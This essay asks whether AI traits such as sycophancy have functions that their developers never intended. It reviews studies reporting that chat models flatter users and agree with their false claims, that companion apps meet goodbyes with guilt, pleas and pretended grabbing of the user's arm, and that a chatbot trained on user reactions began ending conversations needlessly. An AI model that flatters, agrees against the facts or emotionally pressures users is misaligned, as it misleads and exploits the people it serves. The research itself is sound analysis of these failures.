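They also ran a more controlled experiment, in which a language model scored another model's answers. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model using the scores, instructing the scorer to either emphasise or suppress these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the values emphasised than with them suppressed. This is good evidence that a reward for supportiveness can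 strengthen agreement, though the effect was modest. When the researchers chose values at random, emphasising them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

### Separating agreement from warmth

These choices measure approval, but a company may care more about whether people return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the four-version comparison. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four family or household conflicts from Reddit, where other readers had blamed the person who told the story. Each participant read an AI reply, in a warm or neutral tone, that said they were in the right or in the wrong. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use the model again for similar questions.

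The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, gives the estimates needed to compare the four replies:

| Reply | Stated likelihood of returning, compared with a neutral reply that disagrees |
|---|---|
| Neutral tone, disagrees | 0 |
| Warm tone, disagrees | +0.23 |
| Neutral tone, agrees | +0.83 |
| Warm tone, agrees | +0.49 |

This resembles the invented case in which agreement accounts for most of the effect. The effect of warmth alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Warmth seems to have made agreement less attractive, but that result was barely statistically significant in the preprint. The journal article corrects for the number of outcomes tested and reports no significant effect of tone on willingness to return.

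Agreement raised willingness to return in two further experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds, and those whose AI took their side rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. In the other, agreement had a similar effect whether participants believed the reply came from a person or from an AI.

But the disagreeing AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments told people that their conduct was wrong, and there was no neutral version for comparison. People may have wanted to avoid criticism more than they wanted agreement. The experiments also measured whether people said they would use the AI again, not whether they did.

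*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order. All three AIs had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing AI, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

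If people chose responses that made them feel understood, and agreement produced that feeling, then agreement was a cause of their choice and was itself selected for. Similarly, a fan's steep blades cool a laptop by moving air, and we count the steepness as selected for along with the airflow. Agreement would have merely accompanied the feeling only if something else, such as a more careful summary of the person's problem, had produced it.

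Users may not realise that they are rewarding agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeing AI as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. If developers don't notice either, agreement could spread because users like it, even though no one intended it to please them.

### Users who dislike flattery

More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personalities: the default, an "objective" one that put accuracy first, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

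| Personality | Agreed with users' stated views on one benchmark | Accuracy under repeated pushback on another |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

People rated the objective personality as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was the most accurate. Neither sycophantic personality scored significantly better than the default, but with only about 50 people per personality in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference. If the result holds, users' approval would discourage developers from making this model much less agreeable but wouldn't encourage them to make it more agreeable. Agreement could still have a selected function, because selection can maintain a trait without increasing it. However, the objective personality's instructions also encouraged it to point out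 problems in people's reasoning, so people may have rated it lower because of the criticism.

Obvious flattery may backfire. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied whether a model complimented the user and whether it shifted its position towards theirs. A model that did both seemed less authentic and lost trust, while one that shifted its position without compliments gained trust. This fits the hint in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues that agreement works better in a neutral tone. It may also help explain why HH won its test and was then ridiculed, since its praise was obvious.

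Complaints outside the laboratory suggest the same. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. One user wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." About 1.3% of the discussions reported that sycophancy had caused a trust problem, while other users valued the model's support and some used it as a kind of therapist. If users' choices favour anything here, they probably favour agreement that users do not recognise as flattery.

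### Agreement that comes before approval

Models can also become agreeable without anyone rewarding them for it. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training, during a stage that used "verifiable rewards". These depend on whether an answer passes a check, not on whether people like it. Approval is therefore an unlikely explanation for that rise, and the extra agreement looks more like a by-product of training for something else.

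Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that most strongly activated each model's internal patterns associated with sycophancy. For all three models, the top four datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

This does not rule out earlier selection. If people's approval made older models more agreeable, fine-tuning examples written by those models could pass the trait to a new model before anyone rates its answers. Yang and colleagues did not trace the examples back that far. They also studied small, open models, so their results cannot show what happens when a company repeatedly tests versions on millions of customers.

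### Whether newer models are less agreeable

If companies had started to select against agreeableness, newer models should score lower on it, but the evidence is mixed. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes results for GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. When people described deception, irresponsibility or other questionable conduct, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed it in about 4% of its responses, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. For ordinary requests for advice, the share of explicit endorsements rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. These percentages are of all responses, including the many in which the models took no explicit position.

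More recent tests show that the trait persists. Naveed and Fain found it in GPT-5.4-mini's default personality, Huang and colleagues found unsolicited praise in a range of recent models, and Anthropic found sycophancy in Claude. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. These tests use different questions and definitions, so their figures can't be used to establish a trend.

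A lower score would not show that users had stopped rewarding agreement. A company can train a model against a trait that users still like, just as a breeder can select against ears that buyers find cute. A persistently high score would not show that users still reward agreement either, since the trait may remain only because it is hard to remove.

There is fairly strong evidence that agreement wins approval, at least when the agreement is not too obvious. In some datasets, people prefer responses that agree with them, and experiments that control for tone find that agreement makes people more willing to continue or return. In some models, then, agreement probably has the selected function of earning approval during training. There is weaker evidence that companies have kept it because it brings users back. HH's success fits that explanation, but no public record describes a choice between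 versions that differed only in how readily they agreed.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Prolonging a conversation and bringing a user back are both forms of engagement, but they can require different things. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a study at Chai, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters. Chai's system generated four replies to each message, and a smaller "reward model" picked the one the user saw. They trained three reward models on past conversations and compared each with a system that had no reward model, testing each option on a separate group of new users.

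| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at keeping users for a month. A company that selects for longer conversations may therefore get different traits from one that selects for return visits.

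This kind of selection resembles sorting posts in a feed, because the reward model picked among replies without changing the chatbot that wrote them. Prolonging conversations was an intended function of the whole system, but Irvine and colleagues did not identify whether flattery, cliffhangers, better stories or some other feature of the replies made people stay. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%, so a model could score higher on an engagement test partly because it was faster.

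Selecting for approval alone can even work against engagement-seeking. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from users. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the versions trained more strongly for these reactions received more of them. But the most strongly trained version began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a friendly goodbye.

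### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Replies to goodbyes are a more direct test, because trying to keep someone talking after they say they are leaving is clearly engagement-seeking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app. Five of the apps made money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, and 37.4% of their replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

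De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics worked. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the same six replies, except that the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

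| Reply to a goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Inclination to quit the app | Share of manipulative replies in the apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | – |
| Hint that the AI has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 16% |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 13% |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 20% |
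| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 34% |
| Plea that the AI needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 21% |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, but not by making the conversation more enjoyable. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept talking, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

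This evidence is better than the evidence for agreeableness in one respect, because De Freitas and colleagues changed only the reply and observed what people did next. But pleading and pretended force made people much more inclined to quit, while the hint kept them longest without that effect. A company that measured return visits might therefore reject some tactics that a company measuring conversation length would keep.

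The audit also gives some reason to doubt that companies closely fine-tuned the apps' tactics through selection. If they had repeatedly kept whichever replies worked best, the hint should be common. But it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, a smaller share than the pleas, which kept people for less than half as long and put them off the app. Chai had already published its method of selecting replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps, at 13.5%. The characters may have just been imitating clingy people in fiction and online role-play. Weaker selection could still have favoured manipulative replies in general over plain goodbyes, but an audit cannot show which alternatives the companies tried.

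*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the strength of relationship-seeking within a single model by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity. The researchers treated choosing to say goodbye to the AI as a sign of attachment, and people did this most often when the model was moderately relationship-seeking. People who felt more distress at parting also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, though this is only a correlation. If attachment does bring people back, selection for return visits would favour moderate over extreme relationship-seeking.

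There is good evidence that some engagement-seeking replies in companion apps prolong conversations, but only indirect evidence about whether they bring people back or whether companies kept them for either effect. The evidence is even weaker for general assistants. The teasers that OpenAI cut back in GPT-5.3 Instant may well have kept people talking, since they resemble the hint that worked best in the goodbye experiment. But OpenAI has not published a test comparing versions with and without the teasers, which could show whether they had persisted until then because they kept people talking.

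## Whether selected functions of AI traits diverge from what developers intended

Suppose that a chatbot's teasers survived through several versions because they kept people talking, although its developers wanted short, complete answers. On a selection theory, the teasers would be for keeping people talking. On an intentionalist theory, that would be a side effect. The argument that AI traits can have functions their developers did not intend has four premises:

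1. If a trait is kept because of an effect, producing that effect is a selected function of the trait.
2. Training, companies' choices between versions and users' demands keep some traits because of their effects.
3. Some traits of AI models were kept because they won approval or brought users back.
4. The developers did not intend those traits to have those effects.

If all four premises are true, some AI traits have selected functions that differ from their intended ones. The third and fourth premises must concern the same traits and effects, which rules out many products. Meta's chat characters, for example, may have habits that keep people talking, but Meta wanted them to do that.

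### Whether being kept is enough

If the first premise is read loosely, too many effects count as functions. Suppose engineers want to stop a model from giving in to users but cannot do so without damaging its ability to take in new information. The habit persists because it is hard to remove, just as a hard rock persists because it resists erosion. But resisting removal is not the habit's function, and if the engineers did remove it, nobody would say that it had malfunctioned.

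Requiring copies does not exclude every such case. Garson mentions Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned either.

A defender of the argument can narrow the premise to require that the trait did something that led people, or a training process, to keep it over an alternative. Engineers who tolerate the stubborn habit to protect the model's ability to take in information are selecting for that ability, and the habit comes with it. The narrower premise is more plausible, but it makes the third premise harder to establish, because a trait's survival alone is no longer evidence that it has a function.

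Ordinary usage only partly supports this reply. Garson exempts artifacts from his list of lifeless things to which biologists do not ascribe proper functions, so an AI model is at least the right kind of thing to have one. But few people would call flattery defective because it annoyed somebody. A selection theorist has to answer, as Millikan does about the accidental double's heart, that a good theoretical definition can have surprising results. Someone who thinks only intentions give artifacts functions will still reject the premise, and no discovery about AI would settle that disagreement.

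### Whose purposes count when developers do the selecting

Unlike the sea when it sinks a badly lashed canoe, an AI company has purposes when it chooses a model. An opponent of the second premise can therefore argue that the developers do the selecting, and that a trait can be selected only for what they had in mind.

In the early twentieth century, the philosopher Edmond Goblot held that functions are selected effects. According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, he thought that "selection" should cover intelligent design as well as natural selection. On this view, a deliberate choice can give a trait a selected function. It is unclear which effect counts as the function if the people choosing are wrong about why one option did better.

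Garson suggests an answer in his later paper. He accepts that minds take part in some kinds of selection, such as the choice of mates or artifacts, but holds that a trait's function depends on what happened in that selection, not on anyone's present goals or opinions. Suppose users rate one version of a model more highly than another, and the team releases it, believing that its explanations are clearer. In fact the explanations are equally clear, and users preferred that version because it agreed with them. The team was trying to reward clarity, but its choice resulted from the model's agreement with users.

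Selection also depends on raters, users and training algorithms, not only on developers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pretraining does not discourage a false continuation if it is the most likely one, however much the developers care about truth. Similarly, raters who favor answers that agree with them will encourage agreement, whether or not the developers asked for it.

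The objection is partly right, because developers can reject a model over a habit that training rewarded. But they can do this only if they notice the habit, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it approved HH.

### Whether the traits have a history

HH is the best-known flattering model, but it is a poor example for this argument because OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its success with users explains why it was released but, as far as anyone outside the company knows, does not explain any later version. Artiga sees no obvious reason to count a one-off effect as a function if nobody intended it and it does not explain why anything was reproduced.

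This objection does not apply to training, where a habit can pass through many rounds of reinforcement before the public sees the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such training changes a model's tendency to agree with a user's false claim. If the model agrees with probability *p* beforehand, then in an idealised version of the process:

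*change in agreement* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *Z*

An answer with reward *r* has weight *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. The average weight is *m*<sub>1</sub> for answers that agree with the user, *m*<sub>0</sub> for answers that correct the user, and *Z* for all answers. This weighting follows the replicator rule, with the weights as fitness.

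Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and the average weights are 1.5 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. *Z* is then 1.1, and agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would add about half a percentage point. Training of this kind can only amplify habits the model already has, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy is present before preference training.

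Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several answers, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

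These results show that agreement and high reward often occur together, but not that agreement causes the high reward. The formula would give the same result if agreeing answers scored well only because they were more fluent. Sharma and colleagues provide the missing evidence that agreement itself matters, because they adjusted for truthfulness and other qualities and found that people still favoured answers matching the user's beliefs.

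Studies disagree about how much preference training affects sycophancy overall. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research on 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, whereas Yang and colleagues found an increase in fewer than half of their comparisons. The third premise requires only that some traits were kept for their effects. Some were probably kept because they won approval during training, but it is unproven that any were kept because they brought users back.

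### What developers intended, and when they knew

The developers rewarded answers that users liked, so they intended the model to win approval, but they need not have intended it to do so by agreeing with users. Similarly, a team can want a higher return rate without intending any particular trait to produce it. An opponent of the fourth premise who says that the developers did intend the effect, because they intended the model to win approval, overlooks this difference.

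This reply is weaker when a company wants approval for its own sake. If managers want users to be pleased and do not care how, any trait that pleases users serves the managers' purpose. Under the theory of deployment functions, pleasing users would then be a function of the trait, even if nobody knew the trait had this effect. An intentionalist who requires an intention about the trait itself would disagree. On either view, describing the trait as working against the developers' purposes would be misleading.

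Artiga's control condition gives the opponent a better objection, since a company that learns why flattery persists and leaves it alone may be in the position of his gardener. The outcome depends on what the company does with its knowledge:

| What the company knows and does | Is winning approval a selected function of the flattery? | Is it an intended function? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know that flattery is winning approval | Yes | No |
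| It knows and tries to remove the flattery, but raters go on rewarding it | Yes | No |
| It knows and leaves the flattery because removing it would make the model worse at maths | Yes, if raters still reward it | No |
| It knows and leaves the flattery because users like it | Yes | Yes |
| It stops rewarding the flattery, which survives only in old training examples | Not for long, if recent history is what counts | No |

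Knowing about a trait's effect therefore ends the divergence only if the company then keeps the trait for that effect. A company can also know about a trait and fail to remove it, just as many people know about a bad habit but never break it.

Knowledge and control may also belong to different people. A researcher might discover that flattery raises a model's ratings but have no power over its release, while the executive who approves the release knows only that the ratings went up. Unlike the gardener, neither of them has both knowledge and control. If the researcher tells the executive, and she keeps the flattery for the sake of the ratings, raising ratings becomes an intended function of the flattery from then on, though it was not one before.

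OpenAI has known about sycophancy since at least April 2025 and still says it does not want it. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article published by PCWPlus in October 2026, reports that the company is putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when that is justified. If these statements reflect what the people in control want, any remaining flattery is unintended, even though the company knows about it. But they could sincerely oppose conspicuous flattery and still leave some milder agreeableness in place because customers enjoy it.

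### Which theories allow a divergence

The answer also depends on the theory of function, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

| Theory | Can winning approval be a function of flattery if nobody intended it? | When would this stop differing from the intended function? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionalism, including use plans | No, it is a side effect | It never differs |
| Cummins | Yes, as a system function, but this sets no standard that flattery could fail to meet | Does not apply |
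| Millikan | Yes, once later answers or versions copy the flattery because it won approval | When the developers adopt the effect as their purpose |
| Garson | Yes, perhaps within a single network and without copying | When the developers adopt the effect as their purpose |
| Preston | Yes, as a proper function after copying, and as a system function before that | When the developers adopt the effect as their purpose |
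| Artiga | Yes, but only as a marginal function | When someone in control intends the effect, which makes it a paradigm function |

The divergence can also end because the selected function disappears. If function depends on recent selection, flattery that no longer wins approval gradually loses the function of winning it. The same could happen if every candidate model flattered equally, because companies would have no version that flattered less to reject, and their choices could no longer maintain the trait. Raters might still maintain it during training, when they compare individual answers.

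Selection at one stage can favor a trait that selection at another stage works against. Garson gives the example of water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds. A sexually aggressive male may outbreed the other males in his group, but groups with many aggressive males do worse than other groups. Similarly, raters comparing two answers may prefer the flattering one to the frank one, and the company may then reject the version of the model that flatters most. Flattery would still have a selected function from training, even though the company's choice between versions worked against it.

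### Parts, traits and versions

The case for divergence is stronger for traits than for whole versions of a model, because companies choose versions using measures they have picked themselves. OpenAI released HH because users liked it and returned to it. The company wanted both of those things, but it did not want flattery to be why users liked it and came back.

A part of a model that produces flattery may also have another function. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares sycophancy with a model's general ability to revise its answers based on what it has just read. For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples of it giving way to a user. They estimated which weights contributed most to this behaviour and set them to zero, which made the model less sycophantic on new examples as well. They then tested how the model responded to information from other sources,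 which they had not used to choose the weights. They conclude that sycophancy and ordinary updating depend partly on the same weights.

If so, those weights may have the function of adjusting answers to new information, which developers want. Giving way to a mistaken user would be the same process responding to bad evidence. A model's flattery could then have the unintended function of winning approval, even though no part of the model has the function of producing flattery. This would also explain why the trait is hard to remove cleanly, since removing the weights responsible might also make the model ignore valid corrections.

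### What this adds to "the reward was badly specified"

An engineer might think that talk of functions is unnecessary here, because AI researchers already call this a badly specified reward. The developers wanted good advice, but the reward favoured something else, and the model learned that instead.

Shapira and colleagues use the similar phrase "specification failure" more narrowly, for cases such as a reward that is supposed to check whether a proof is correct but favours agreeable proofs. The case is different for a reward model that learns from people's preferences. If people prefer agreement, a reward model that favours it has learned their preferences accurately, and the fault lies in the preferences or in the decision to rely on them. Still, the engineer can reasonably call the whole arrangement badly specified, because it did not reward what the developers wanted.

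The concept of selected functions may explain why a trait can return after a fix. Suppose a company retrains a model on examples of tactful disagreement, and its rate of agreement with false claims falls from 30% to 10%. The company then resumes preference training with the same raters, starting each round from the previous round's model. If agreeing answers still have 1.5 times the weight of corrections, the rate rises to 14%, 20%, 27% and then 36% over four rounds. The trait returns because the retraining left in place the process that had selected it.

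Shapira and colleagues propose changing that process with a penalty for agreeing with false claims:

*penalty* = (1 ÷ β) × ln(*m*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *m*<sub>0</sub>)

If corrections already have the greater weight, the penalty is zero. In the example, with β equal to 1, the penalty is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Subtracting this from the reward of each agreeing answer makes the average weights equal, so the rate stays at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained model the least of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement.

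The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be subtle. A model might mention only the facts that support the user's view without ever saying that the user is right. If the detector misses this, training will favour it, replacing open agreement with a kind that is harder to see.

Companies could also change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the prompt writers share the mistakes in their prompts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes another approach, which is to change the instructions a model gets during training so that they ask for the behaviour that earns reward. This is meant to teach the model to follow instructions instead of disobeying them for reward.

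Some evidence suggests that agreeableness outlasts attempts to fix it. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian report on Stanford research, Губайловский says that nearly half of the documented weaknesses of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models almost never invent references, but three weaknesses became stronger, including agreeing with users. One would expect this if users dislike false references but reward agreement, although other explanations are possible. Impressions of individual products are less consistent. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the journalist's own five tests gave a different result.

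The engineer can reply that the word "function" is unnecessary here. Saying that the raters still prefer agreement explains the relapse just as well, and Shapira and colleagues do all their mathematics without a theory of function. This reply is largely correct, because the explanation depends on a causal claim about what keeps the trait in place. Anyone who accepts that claim can predict the relapse, with or without the word "function".

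An advantage of functional language is that it covers more than the reward. Users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return put pressure on OpenAI without supplying a reward signal, and so did the managers who set a target for daily use. Several such pressures can maintain the same trait, so correcting the reward may not be enough. Asking what flattery does for the people who keep choosing it draws attention to all these pressures. *Functional Explanation in Economics* similarly argues that identifying functions can be a key part of explanation in the social sciences, though it accepts that functions alone cannot fully explain behaviour.

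### Two standards for one answer

A second possible advantage of functional language is that it provides two standards for judging an answer. Suppose an aspiring novelist asks a model about her weak first chapter, the model calls it brilliant, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. The answer fails by the developers' standard because it is bad advice, but it succeeds by the standard of the flattery's selected function because it won her approval. If a more suspicious writer gets the same reply, recognises it as flattery and closes the app, the answer fails by both standards.

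Functions are normative only in a non-moral sense, so a trait's selected function implies nothing about what anyone ought to want. This answers the sceptical objection that the selected function is not much of a standard because nobody will repair flattery that fails to please, and the novelist has no reason to wish it had worked better.

The two standards still help predict which failures will correct themselves. Flattery that annoys people earns bad ratings and complaints, so a company may remove it even without a policy against it. If people enjoy the flattery, they rate it well, and it is likely to persist until somebody deliberately looks for it. This may partly explain why the outcry of April 2025 led to the removal of HH but not of the milder GG.

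An engineer could express the same prediction by comparing a model's reward with an independent measure of the quality of its advice. The vocabulary of functions adds no new measurement, but it makes clear that "the model failed" can mean the model failed at what its flattery was selected for or at what its developers built it to do. A model can get better at the first while getting worse at the second.

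### Responsibility for functions nobody intended

A company is still responsible for an effect that it selected for without intending it. A clothing manufacturer that pays its workers by the garment and never inspects the stitching has not asked for loose seams, but it chose the payment system and could have checked the clothes. An AI company similarly chooses its raters, measures of success and tests, and it can be careless about them without wanting a flattering model.

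Evidence of selection also does not prove that anyone meant to manipulate users. The states suing OpenAI are making a claim about its intentions. Records showing that developers repeatedly rejected less agreeable versions because fewer people returned to them would be good evidence of a selected function. They would be good evidence of an intended function only if the people choosing between versions knew that agreeableness was the reason more users returned. If they did not know, the question would be whether they should have found out. After the complaints of April 2025, it became much harder for any developer to claim that it had no reason to investigate.
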